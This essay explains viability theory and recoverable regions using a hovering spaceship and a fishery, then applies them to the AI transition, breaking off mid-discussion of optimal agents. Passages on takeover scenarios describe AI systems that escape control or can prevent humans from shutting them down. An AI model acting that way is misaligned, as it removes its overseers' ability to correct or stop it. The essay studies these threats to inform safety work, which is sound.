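# Locating points of no return when the dynamics of the AI transition are unknown

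## What is a point of no return, and how is it computed when the dynamics are known?

A point of no return is the boundary between the states of a system from which some course of action can still avert a given failure and the states from which none can. People use the phrase for fish stocks, ice sheets, patients, and the AI transition, the period in which AI systems take over a growing share of the work and decisions that now fall to humans. In the AI transition, the failure is usually human extinction or a lasting loss of human control, and the point of no return is the last moment at which anyone could still prevent it. For a well-understood machine, an engineer can calculate the boundary with a method from viability theory, a branch of mathematics that also gives exact meanings to words such as "recoverable" and "doomed".

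The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin founded viability theory in the 1970s. Heim (2019), in *Viability in State-Action Space*, a doctoral thesis on legged robots, traces it to observations of systems such as economies and Darwinian evolution, which never seem to come to rest and yet do not descend into chaos. The classical tools for studying dynamics test whether a system converges to an equilibrium. Viability theory uses a weaker criterion. Given a list of outcomes to avoid, it identifies the states from which the system can go on avoiding them. Roboticists have taken up the theory because a running robot never settles either, and its designers mainly want it not to fall over.

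### From four inputs to one region

The calculation needs four inputs. The *state* is the list of quantities, at a given moment, that the system's future depends on. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state from the current state and the action taken. The *control set* contains the interventions available to those trying to steer the system, and the *failure set* contains the states that count as the catastrophe. Heim treats failure as absorbing, meaning a system that enters the failure set never leaves it.

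These inputs determine the *recoverable region*, the set of all states from which some sequence of available interventions keeps the system out of the failure set permanently. Mathematicians call this region the viability kernel. Its boundary is the *edge*, or point of no return.

In symbols, let s be a state, a an action from the control set A, and T the dynamics, so that the next state is T(s, a). Let F be the failure set. The recoverable region V is then the largest set of states outside F with the following property:

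for every s in V there is an action a in A such that T(s, a) is also in V.

The definition of V refers to V itself, but this circularity is harmless. Every state in V has an action that leads back into V, so the system can stay in V indefinitely. Because V is the largest such set, it includes every state from which someone could save the system.

Every state is therefore failed, doomed or recoverable. A doomed state lies outside both F and V. The system has not failed yet, but every available course of action ends in failure. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (Massiani, Heim and Trimpe, 2021) points out that a controller that only avoids the failure set is not safe, because it can still enter a doomed state. The controller has to look ahead, and how far ahead is not known in advance.

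The definition assumes that a state and an action together determine what happens next. If chance plays a part, each state has a probability of staying out of F under the best available policy, rather than being simply recoverable or not. Calling a state "recoverable" means only that a way to stay out of F exists, not that anyone will find it or take it.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

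Ocaña Anaya, De Lara and colleagues (2018), in *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models*, set out a simple procedure for finding V. Start with V₀, all the states outside the failure set. Delete every state from which no available action leads back into V₀, and call the remainder V₁. Then go through V₁ in the same way, because a state may have survived the first pass only by way of a neighbour that has since gone. In general,

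Vₖ₊₁ = all s in Vₖ such that T(s, a) is in Vₖ for some a in A.

The procedure stops when a pass deletes nothing. Every remaining state then has an action that leads to a remaining state, which is the property that defines V. No pass deletes a recoverable state, because every recoverable state has a recoverable successor.

The number of the pass in which the algorithm removes a doomed state is the largest number of steps for which good steering can put off failure. A state removed in the first pass fails at the next step whatever anyone does, while one removed in the hundredth can hold out for up to a hundred steps.

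If the number of states is finite, the procedure must end, because every pass except the last deletes at least one state. In *A Learnable Safety Measure*, Heim, von Rohr and colleagues (2019) add a bound on how long a system can remain in doomed states before it fails. A path through doomed states can never visit the same state twice, because a system that could return to a state could repeat the loop forever and never fail. Failure therefore arrives after at most as many steps as there are doomed states. The bound is of little use in a large system, where the number of doomed states may be enormous.

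When the state varies continuously, the deletions can continue forever, approaching a limit that contains V but equals it only under further conditions. Engineers usually replace the continuum with a grid and have a computer do the deleting. Heim and Spröwitz (2018) did this in *Beyond Basins of Attraction* for simple models of a running leg, with one number for the state and one for the action, on a grid of 800 by 800 points. Mitchell notes in *Approximations of Viability and Discriminating Kernels* that the computation grid methods require grows exponentially with the number of quantities in the state. Ten quantities at 800 values each would make about 10²⁹ states. For particular classes of system, faster methods find sets that lie inside the recoverable region or enclose it. Heim and Spröwitz say these methods can generally handle up to six to ten dimensions.

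### A hovering spaceship

Heim and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a small example. A spaceship hovers in a gravitational field that grows stronger towards the ground. Its five possible states are numbered from the top down, and state 5 is a crash. At each step the pilot can let the ship fall or fire the thrusters at one of two levels. From state 4, all three settings lead to the crash. From state 3, only one setting keeps the ship from sinking, and it holds the ship at 3. If more thrust never brings the ship lower, this must be the stronger of the two thruster levels.

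The algorithm needs two passes:

1. V₀ is {1, 2, 3, 4}. Every setting at state 4 leads to 5, which is outside the set, so state 4 goes. The other three states stay, and V₁ is {1, 2, 3}.
2. State 3 has a setting that holds it at 3. States 1 and 2 each have at least one setting that leaves the ship at 1, 2 or 3. Nothing goes, and the procedure stops.

The recoverable region is {1, 2, 3}, and its edge lies between 3 and 4. A ship at 4 will crash on the next step at any setting, even though it is still intact and its engines work. An observer who checked only for wreckage would report no failure.

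State 3 is barely recoverable. Heim and colleagues measure how recoverable a state is by counting the actions that keep failure avoidable, and state 3 has only one. A competent pilot could hover there forever, but a pilot who chose among the three settings at random would have a one-in-three chance of remaining recoverable after one step and a 1 in 243 chance after five.

State 3 also shows that "recoverable" does not mean "reversible". A ship at 3 can never climb back to 1 or 2, so it has permanently lost those higher positions and the slack that went with them, but it need never crash. Ordinary speech blurs this distinction. In aviation, the point of no return is the place beyond which an aircraft lacks the fuel to fly back to where it took off, but a pilot who passes it can still land safely somewhere else. Control theorists call a region a controllable set if every state in it can be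 reached from every other, and Heim shows that this is a stronger requirement than viability. A system can also stay recoverable without ever reaching its goal. Heim and colleagues give the example of a walking robot that never has to fall even though obstacles block its path to its goal.

### What moves the edge

Suppose the ship loses the one setting that could hold it at state 3, while gravity, the crash at state 5 and the ship's position stay the same. State 4 drops out in the first pass as before. The two remaining settings at state 3 lead only to 4 or 5, so state 3 also drops out, by the second pass at the latest. The edge has moved up past state 3, and it moves further if state 2 depended on the lost setting or could avoid the crash only by sinking to 3. Losing either of the other settings would have made no difference to a ship at 3, since neither could prevent a crash from there.

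A continuous version of the same example, which Heim and colleagues give with full equations, lets one put numbers on the shift. The position s now grows as the ship sinks, with the ground at s = 2. It changes at the rate

0.1 + tanh(0.75 s) − a,

where the first two terms are gravity and a is the thrust, which can take any value from 0 to 0.5. (The function tanh rises smoothly from 0 towards 1.) Full thrust exactly balances gravity at s ≈ 0.56. At or above that height the ship can hold its position or climb. Below it, even full thrust leaves the ship sinking, and gravity strengthens on the way down. So the edge is at 0.56, well over half the distance to the ground is doomed, and solving the equation shows how deceptive the doomed zone can be: a ship that starts at 0.57 and fires its engines at full thrust stays in the air for about ten seconds before it crashes. With the engines off it would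 last less than two.

Each of the four inputs affects the result:

| Change to the example | Where the edge lies |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 |
| Control set: maximum thrust falls from 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.27 |
| Dynamics: the constant part of gravity rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.41 |
| Failure set: the ground is at 1 instead of 2 | 0.56 |
| Failure set: the ground is at 0.4 instead of 2 | 0.4 |
| State: fuel is limited and the ship cannot refuel | No recoverable region |

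When the maximum thrust falls, every ship between 0.27 and 0.56 goes from recoverable to doomed without moving. Raising the ground to 1 does not move the edge; it only makes ships that were already doomed crash sooner. Limiting fuel has a more drastic effect. Height alone no longer describes the state, because two ships at the same height with different amounts of fuel have different futures. Gravity pulls at every height, so a ship that must eventually run out of fuel must eventually crash. The definition has no time horizon, so even a ship with a century of fuel counts as doomed.

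A state can also be recoverable even though most of the pilot's possible actions in it are unsafe. In the continuous example, the pilot can change the thrust only once a second. When the ship is anywhere between about 0.20 and 0.56, one second with the engines off is enough to carry it over the edge.

The doomed zone is wide partly because Heim and colleagues chose the gravity to make it so. The running models of Heim and Spröwitz have hardly any such zone, and a runner that can avoid falling at the next step can nearly always avoid falling indefinitely. The gap between the edge and the visible failure depends on the particular system and can't be worked out from the definition alone.

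The control set is easy to overlook because a machine's hardware determines it, but in a managed system it also depends on policy. Ocaña Anaya and colleagues apply the method to hake and anchovy off Peru, where the hake eat the anchovy. They require both stocks to stay above a minimum every year, and they require a minimum catch of each species to represent the economic side of the fishery. If neither stock would shrink at these minimum levels, the deletions stop after a single pass. The recoverable region is then every pair of stock levels that is above the minimums today and would still be above them next year if the boats took only the minimum catch.

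Some stocks pass this year's test but will fail next year's, for instance when there is enough anchovy but also many hake. These stocks cannot be saved while the minimum catch stands. Lowering the minimum would make some of them recoverable without any change in the biology. A government that refuses to consider deeper cuts therefore brings the point of no return closer.

### Two ways to misplace the edge

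An estimate of the edge can be wrong in two directions. In a *conservative error*, the estimate falls short of the true edge, and the people steering the system avoid states that were safe. In an *aggressive error*, the estimate falls beyond the true edge, so the system can cross it while they still believe the state is recoverable.

In the continuous spaceship example, the edge is at 0.56. A pilot who believes it is at 0.4 and never sinks past that point will never crash, but gives up any benefit of flying between 0.4 and 0.56 and never learns that this range was safe. A pilot who believes the edge is at 0.7 may sink to 0.6, thinking it safe. Full thrust then gains about seven seconds, but the ship can no longer avoid crashing, even though it has not yet reached 0.7.

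Engineers usually prefer underestimating the safe region to overestimating it. Heim observes that sets computed to lie inside the true region keep their guarantee of safety but are often far too cautious. That guarantee is unavailable when the dynamics are unknown. Heim and colleagues also estimated the region by trial and error, without a model, but recommend this only where failures are "costly but not critical".

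Massiani and colleagues show that an estimate of the recoverable region can be wrong in many places without doing harm. They consider a controller that ranks the available actions in every state. For it to behave as it would with perfect knowledge of the region, a safety rule must permit the best safe action and forbid every unsafe action that the controller ranks at least as high. The rule may wrongly permit other unsafe actions, because the controller will never take them, and it may wrongly forbid safe actions that the controller would not have taken anyway. An aggressive error therefore causes a crash only where the controller's preferred course would cross the region's true edge, and a conservative error worsens performance only where it rules out the best safe course.

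## What is missing when the system is the AI transition?

Heim and colleagues could compute the edge for their spaceship because they had chosen all four inputs themselves. For the AI transition, nobody has a complete and accepted version of any of them. AI companies keep much of the present state secret, and people disagree about which interventions are available and which outcomes count as failure. As of late 2026, the evidence on the dynamics is still consistent with very different futures.

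### The state

A description of the state would have to include every quantity that the later course of the transition depends on. These surely include the capabilities of the best models and the computing power available to train new ones. They probably also include the share of AI research that AI systems carry out, the reliability of the methods for controlling those systems, and governments' readiness to intervene. Nobody has shown that such a list is complete, and omitting one quantity can change the answer entirely. For example, adding limited fuel to the spaceship's state left it with no recoverable region.

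Some of these quantities are hidden. Companies often use new models in their own research before releasing them. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, found that public information about this work depends almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

What a developer withholds can matter. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's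 July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. Even with private data, then, it was hard to tell whether the models had crossed it.

Capability also has more than one dimension. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled humans at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. Anthropic says this shortfall in judgement separates today's AI from a system that could design its own successor. An average score over both kinds of task would hide the shortfall.

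### The control set

A definition from 2020 puts the control set at the centre. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argues that people planning their work around AI risk should not plan for the day AI systems take political control of the world. They should plan for the day they themselves lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which might come years earlier. Kokotajlo calls that day the point of no return and gives three examples of how it could arrive:

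- A developer has a superhuman AI agent safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it, that is, how to make it pursue the goals its developers intend. Rivals will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weaker systems are spread through the economy. Capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and the systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow down.
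- AI is still not very capable except at persuasion, but persuasion tools have damaged public reasoning so badly that no one can get governments or AI projects to take the risk seriously.

In the second and third examples, the people who might have intervened have lost the means to do so, even if the AI systems cannot overpower anyone.

Kokotajlo's date is close to the edge of the recoverable region but not identical to it, because people also lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly when it has already fallen to almost nothing. In that case the situation is safe. The definition works as a warning only if the risk is still high when people lose their influence over it.

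Zack Davis, replying to the essay, objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a class of interventions. Davis's example is a one-kilogram ball in free fall. When it becomes impossible to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. If the only tool is a net that breaks when the ball's momentum exceeds some limit X, the point of no return comes after X/9.8 seconds, because the ball gains 9.8 units of momentum every second. A net with a limit of 19.6 gives two seconds, and a net twice as strong gives four. Davis argued that it would be a mistake to treat the point of no return as a fact that exists beforehand and that we could use to decide how strong a net to buy.

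The viability definition is consistent with Davis here, since the spaceship's edge moved when its maximum thrust fell. But depending on the control set doesn't make an edge a matter of opinion, because physics determines the time limit once someone has specified the net.

Davis also doubted that there would be a single date to find. Control over something as complicated as the AI transition is probably lost gradually, through many events, and anyone pessimistic about alignment should think that most of it is already lost. On this view, some was lost when OpenAI launched, and some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not give up his other work to focus on the problem. A historian could record a definite date for a takeover, but the date they gave for the point of no return would depend on their assumptions about what people could have done instead.

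Kokotajlo replied that the definition had always been relative to a "we" with a certain amount of influence, and that the loss was meant to be measured against the influence this group has now. Even if the group had far more influence five years ago, the point of no return comes when it loses most of what remains. The original essay also allowed that control might fade over several years, and that the fading might already have begun.

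This answers the objection that the point must lie in the past, but it makes the date depend on when someone asks. Suppose influence halves every year and a group regards losing 90% of current influence as decisive. Today it will place the point a little over three years ahead, and next year it will do the same. A fixed standard avoids this. For example, one could call the situation lost once no available policy has at least a 5% chance of avoiding failure. Someone would still have to choose the 5%, and a gradual decline gives no reason to prefer it to 10%.

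In 2025, Gabriel Alfour further distinguished between hard and soft points of no return. At a *hard* point, AI systems can prevent humanity from turning them off. At a *soft* point, people could still turn them off but no longer want to, because the systems have become too entangled with the economy, the military, geopolitics or people's romantic relationships. Alfour expects the soft point to come first and considers it roughly as irrecoverable as the hard one.

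One reader responded that the soft point had clearly already passed. Another cited GPT-4o, which OpenAI discontinued when it launched GPT-5 and then revived for paying users because the public liked it. A more serious difficulty is that political will can return. Mass unemployment might bring an anti-AI government to power, so losing that will does not sound like a point of no return. Alfour answered that the soft point meant something worse than a present lack of will, with everything so captive that no independent will to govern is left.

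In terms of the four inputs, the disagreement is about where political will belongs. If an analyst treats unwillingness as fixed, a shutdown is no longer in the control set and the edge moves closer, much as a fixed minimum catch moved it closer for the Peruvian fishery. If the analyst instead treats will as part of the state, it can fall and recover. The soft point is then where no available action can restore enough will in time, and locating it requires a theory of how political will changes.

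### The failure set

Everyone would include human extinction in the failure set, which makes the set look easier to specify, but it is harder to say which outcomes short of extinction belong in it and what routes lead to them. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. Under the *decisive* hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event caused by superintelligent AI kills everyone or causes an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a trigger causes an unrecoverable collapse.

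Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with an imaginary world in 2040. Personalised propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. None of these problems is an existential catastrophe alone, but Kasirzadeh argues that they interact, because economic, political and military systems depend on one another and a failure in one can set off failures in the others. At some threshold, a modest shock can do damage that it would not have done in a healthier society.

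Each hypothesis calls for a different calculation. On the decisive pathway, an analyst might describe the state mainly through the abilities and goals of a few AI systems. On the accumulative pathway, the state has to include the resilience of institutions, and the analyst must also decide what shocks to plan for. A fragile society may survive indefinitely if no shock hits it, but it is already doomed if a large enough shock is certain to come eventually and nobody can restore its resilience beforehand. Kasirzadeh's analysis describes critical thresholds but leaves their values to other work.

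Both definitions also contain the word "unrecoverable", which creates a circularity that the spaceship example did not have. Calculating the recoverable region requires an independently specified failure set, such as contact with the ground. If failure itself means "a decline from which humanity cannot recover", the analyst has to know which states are recoverable before starting the calculation. The analyst can avoid this by defining failure through concrete conditions, such as a population below some number or the absence of any human institution able to shut down the major AI systems. People will disagree about which conditions to include. Some will shift the edge of the recoverable region, while others, like raising the ground in the spaceship example, will only change how soon the failure becomes visible.

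### The dynamics

Much of the argument about the dynamics concerns one feedback loop. AI systems help with AI research, the research produces better AI systems, and those systems help more. Against this, each new idea may be harder to find than the last. A simple model combines both effects. Let A be the capability of AI systems and let A′ be the amount it grows per year:

A′ = A^(1+k).

The number k is the feedback parameter. If k is zero, A grows exponentially, at the same percentage rate every year. If k is positive, better AI speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty slows it down, and the percentage rate rises. If k is negative, the difficulty wins and the percentage rate falls. For any k other than zero, starting from A = 1, the solution after t years is

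A = (1 − kt)^(−1/k).

The table compares a slightly negative k with a slightly positive one.

| Feedback parameter | A after 1 year | A after 5 years | A after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = −0.1 | 2.59 | 58 | 1,024 |
| k = 0 | 2.72 | 148 | 22,026 |
| k = +0.1 | 2.87 | 1,024 | Infinite |

After one year, the path with positive feedback is only 11% higher than the path with negative feedback. After five years it is almost 18 times as high, and at ten years it becomes infinite. No real quantity can do that, so the model must stop being accurate before then, when chips, energy or something else runs short. It may still describe the years when the important decisions are made.

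The two laws are harder to tell apart in the first year than the table suggests, because the starting pace is also uncertain. If research under k = −0.1 begins 11% faster, both paths reach 2.87 after one year and never differ by more than 3% during that year. Four years later they reach 83 and 1,024. An observer whose measure of AI capability has an error of a few per cent would therefore be unable to tell which law holds in the first year, when knowing would be most useful.

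Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran into this problem in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), when it fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted later results. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. This suggests a single speed-up, but several steadily accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

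The most detailed evidence on the feedback itself comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November 2026 and based on about eleven weeks of access to the company's internal data and staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, the speed-up was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but with much less confidence.

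In the model, the percentage growth rate is 1/(1 − kt), which doubles halfway to the divergence. With k = +0.1, it doubles in year five and the divergence comes in year ten. If Anthropic's pace had doubled smoothly over a single year, through feedback alone, the model would diverge one year later, whatever the size of k. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by extrapolation: if the acceleration compounds, superintelligence could arrive within a year. If a better training method had instead raised the pace once, growth could continue from the new rate with k at zero or below, and nothing would diverge. The size of the speed-up does not distinguish these two cases, but its cause and later course might.

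Cotra treats the amount of work AI must already be doing as evidence for compounding. Capability depends on training compute and algorithms, so doubling the overall pace requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain needs four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, but says the guess could be well off in either direction. Staff estimated a factor of about twelve in informal polls, which METR regarded as very weak evidence.

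The same chain of reasoning gives a much smaller result if it starts from a smaller gain. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in engineering work at 1.6 and the resulting speed-up in overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2, because engineering is one part of the labour, labour is one input to better algorithms, and algorithms are one component of progress. Both calculations include the same bottlenecks, and differ mainly in the size of the gain they assume was measured and the end of the chain where they assume it was measured.

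Evidence on the cause is mixed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview model earlier in 2026, quotes Anthropic's account of the jump. The company interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. A sharp acceleration can therefore happen without feedback. In Cotra's reading, METR accepts that several causes may have started the speed-up but thinks AI is probably the main reason it has continued. The second judgement matters most for k, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it.

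Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check the conclusion, though publishing the evidence might not have settled the matter, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. METR also cautions that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade and might not extend to "messy" ones, as Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the latest year look faster by comparison.

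Heavy use of AI in research also does not show by itself that progress is accelerating. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI could contribute a great deal while only keeping progress at its old speed, which in the model means a k close to zero.

METR also looked for changes of pace in public records of discoveries up to August 2026. The curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, disclosed 9 security vulnerabilities in 2025 and 36 in the first half of 2026. Progress in mathematics had sped up somewhat, though METR found this harder to measure. Seven long-running records of improvements in algorithms, including a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, showed no clear acceleration. The feedback loop depends on better algorithms, so this looks like weak evidence against a large k. It is weak because companies have good reason to keep such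 improvements secret, and METR thinks it quite plausible that they do.

More data may not bring agreement. Toner and colleagues describe a July 2025 workshop where some participants expected rapid progress towards full automation of AI research and others expected a plateau. Each side could fit new results into its own assumptions about how the research works. Someone who believes that judgement is the bottleneck will not change their mind because AI writes more code. The workshop report concludes that an explosive acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

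### One run, with participants who read the forecasts

In other fields, researchers would estimate a parameter like k by repeating the process under different conditions, but the AI transition is happening only once. Around the time of the acceleration Epoch AI reported, developers made several changes within a few months. They began to use more compute when running their models, relied more heavily on reinforcement learning (training by reward for successful results), and produced the first reasoning models. Nobody can rerun 2024 with only one of these changes to isolate its effect. Comparing companies helps a little, but they copy one another, so they are not independent trials.

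Another problem is that forecasts can change the course of AI development, because the people who determine it read them and respond. Calculating the spaceship's edge has no such effect on gravity. While METR was still studying Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models. A general slowdown would make the earlier pace a poor guide to the later one.

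Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that describing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. If so, publishing some of the measurements that would help outsiders estimate the dynamics would also change those dynamics.

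With only one run, even scoring a forecast afterwards is hard. Suppose that researchers announce an edge two years away, governments respond by restricting AI development, and no catastrophe follows. The announcement may have been a false alarm, or it may have been correct and the restrictions averted the catastrophe. Telling the two apart would require knowing what would have happened without the restrictions, which depends on the same unknown dynamics.

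## Can the edge be learned from experience without crossing it?

Engineers often have to control a machine whose dynamics they do not fully know, and they have developed several ways to estimate its recoverable region from data. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) points out that the task is circular, because an accurate estimate of the dynamics requires data, but collecting that data safely depends on already knowing something about the dynamics. Engineers usually get around this by starting from behaviour known to be safe and moving outwards in steps small enough for the existing data to justify.

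### Enlarging a safe set

Many of these methods use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical technique for estimating an unknown function from limited measurements. The engineer first specifies how similar the function's values at two points should be, given the distance between the points. The technique then gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every point. The standard deviation is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them.

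Suppose the unknown function is a safety margin, positive where the machine is safe and negative where it fails. Before any test, the engineer estimates the margin to be 0 everywhere, with a standard deviation of 1. One exact measurement then gives a margin of 2. If the correlation between the margins at two points a distance d apart is exp(−d²/2), a common choice, the estimates are as follows.

| Distance from the test | Estimated margin | Standard deviation | Estimate minus two standard deviations |
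|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.76 | 0.47 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 1.21 | 0.80 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.99 | −1.71 |

A cautious engineer might accept a new setting only if the last column is positive, which allows a move of up to 0.83. If a test at that distance also goes well, the accepted range grows again.

The size of the step depends on an assumption, because the table's unit of distance is the distance over which the engineer expects the margin to change substantially. If the real margin changes twice as fast, the same rule should have allowed a move of only 0.42. The engineer may then be moving too far, and the calculation will not reveal it.

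A margin measured at one point is little help in predicting where the machine will go next, so control engineers usually apply the technique to the dynamics. Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues did this in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014), to avoid both constraints so tight that they ruin performance and looser, learned constraints that turn out to be wrong. The Gaussian process gives a range of plausible dynamics, which a computer uses to work out a cautious set of states in which the machine can stay safe. As Heim and colleagues describe the method, the machine explores this set, the new data refine the model, and the set can usually grow.

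Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues combined such a set with a supervisor in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017). The learning program controls the machine in almost all states, and the supervisor takes over only in those it classes as critical for safety. They demonstrated this on a small four-rotor drone learning to follow a vertical path close to the ground. The method kept working when the initial policy was uninformative, when the safe set was inaccurate and when strong disturbances hit the drone. They also stressed that a safety guarantee is only as good as the model behind it.

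The method of Brogat-Motte and colleagues shows what a full guarantee looks like. It needs no model of the dynamics, but it does need at least one control (a programme of steering commands) that is known to be safe. It then repeats three steps:

1. Run the chosen control many times from the same starting conditions and record where the system goes.
2. Update the estimates of the dynamics, of the probability of staying safe, and of the probability of ending somewhere from which the system can be reset.
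3. Among the controls whose cautious estimates pass both the safety threshold and the reset threshold, choose the one about which the model is most uncertain.

The process stops when no accepted control has an uncertainty above a chosen level η. Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold and each control gets enough runs, then with high probability the process stops, every control it tries meets both thresholds, and the errors in the final estimates are at most proportional to η.

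Greater precision (a smaller η) can require many more runs. For sufficiently smooth dynamics, the bound on the number of rounds grows as 1/η³, and the number of runs per round can grow as the cube of the number of rounds. Halving η therefore multiplies the bound on rounds by 8 and the total number of runs by up to 4,096.

Caution also limits what the method learns. Brogat-Motte and colleagues simulated a vehicle in a square area with a patch of turbulence and ran the method for 1,000 rounds. With no safety threshold, its predictions of how safe a control would be had a mean squared error of 0.0023. When it was allowed at most a 10% chance of leaving the safe area, the error was 0.70. Guessing 0.5 for every control would have given an error of no more than 0.25. The formula's estimate of safety falls towards zero far from the controls already tried, so most of the errors were probably conservative,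 with the method treating safe but untested controls as dangerous.

Exploration of this kind can also stop early. Controls that only just meet the threshold need very precise estimates before the method can accept them, so they become bottlenecks. If an unsafe zone separates two safe ones, the method may never leave the one it started in.

*Finite-Sample-Based Reachability for Safe Control with Gaussian Process Dynamics* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) aims to control a machine safely using data fixed in advance. The controller draws many possible versions of the dynamics from the Gaussian process and accepts a plan only if it works under all of them. With enough draws, at least one is very likely to be close to the true dynamics, though the number required grows roughly exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. As the machine runs, the controller discards draws that conflict with its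 observations. Prajapat and colleagues prove that the machine satisfies its constraints at all times with a probability the user chooses. The proof requires bounded noise, a known limit on how irregular the dynamics are, and a set of states in which the machine can safely remain. Every plan must end in that set.

### Learning how many options are left

Heim and colleagues learn the recoverable region directly, without modeling the dynamics. They estimate a safety measure, the quantity of actions in a state that keep failure avoidable. An action's measure is that of the state it leads to, so an action with measure zero leads either to failure or to a state from which failure is unavoidable.

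Under the learning rule, the program records a zero after each action if the machine failed, and otherwise records its current estimate for the new state. Zeros therefore spread backwards from the failures. Once the hovering spaceship from the earlier example has crashed from state 4 at every setting, state 4 has an estimate of zero. Any setting that takes the ship from state 3 to state 4 then also gets a zero the next time the program tries it. Until those crashes happen, a doomed state can keep a positive estimate, because the ship in it is still flying.

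The program keeps two estimates of the recoverable region, because learning and acting call for different attitudes to doubt:

- The *optimistic set* contains every action with a reasonable chance of a measure above zero. The program uses it to calculate the measure of each state. If this set started out too small, the program could give a viable action a zero by mistake.
- The *cautious set* contains only actions that very probably leave some options open. The program chooses from this set, and takes the action whose measure is most uncertain, since that action will teach it the most. If the set is empty, it takes the action most likely to be safe.

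After a failure, the program restarts the machine from a random state that it considers safe.

Heim and colleagues tested the method on two simulated machines, a spaceship and a running leg. For the spaceship, they deliberately gave the program a poor initial estimate, most of which lay outside the true region. After 250 actions, the program had nearly found the true region and had crashed about 20 times, or on 8% of its actions. The leg also failed on 8% of its actions, about 40 times in 500. Heim and colleagues conclude that using the estimate during learning greatly reduces failures, but they report no run without it for comparison.

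*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that learns a model of the dynamics and trains a safety filter inside that model, where failures do no harm. The filter overrides actions that lead either to failure or to parts of the model that are too uncertain. On two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a moving cart and making a two-legged figure walk, the program had at least 100 times fewer failures than three other methods, one of which had no safety mechanism. On the cart task, none of its ten runs had more than one failure. Failures were counted only after every method had received an initial batch of experience. The method without safety mechanisms performed best at the tasks themselves, and on the walking task the new method was slow to expand the region where its model was reliable.

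The running leg also shows when a program can locate an edge without crossing it. Along most of the edge, the measure shrank gradually as the leg approached, so the program could infer the edge's location after few or no failures. Along one side, the measure dropped abruptly, and the program had to fail many times to find the edge there.

None of this guarantees safety during learning. Heim and colleagues say that safety is guaranteed only once the estimate has converged, and their convergence proof for doomed states assumes unlimited random trials of every action in every state. With those trials, the program would learn the whole edge, but only by crossing it repeatedly and being restarted each time.

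### Exploring enough to be optimal

The methods above can leave part of the recoverable region unexplored. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens to an agent that must explore all of it. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 after every action. It is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best still available from its current position. A computable environment is one whose probabilities a program can calculate to any precision.

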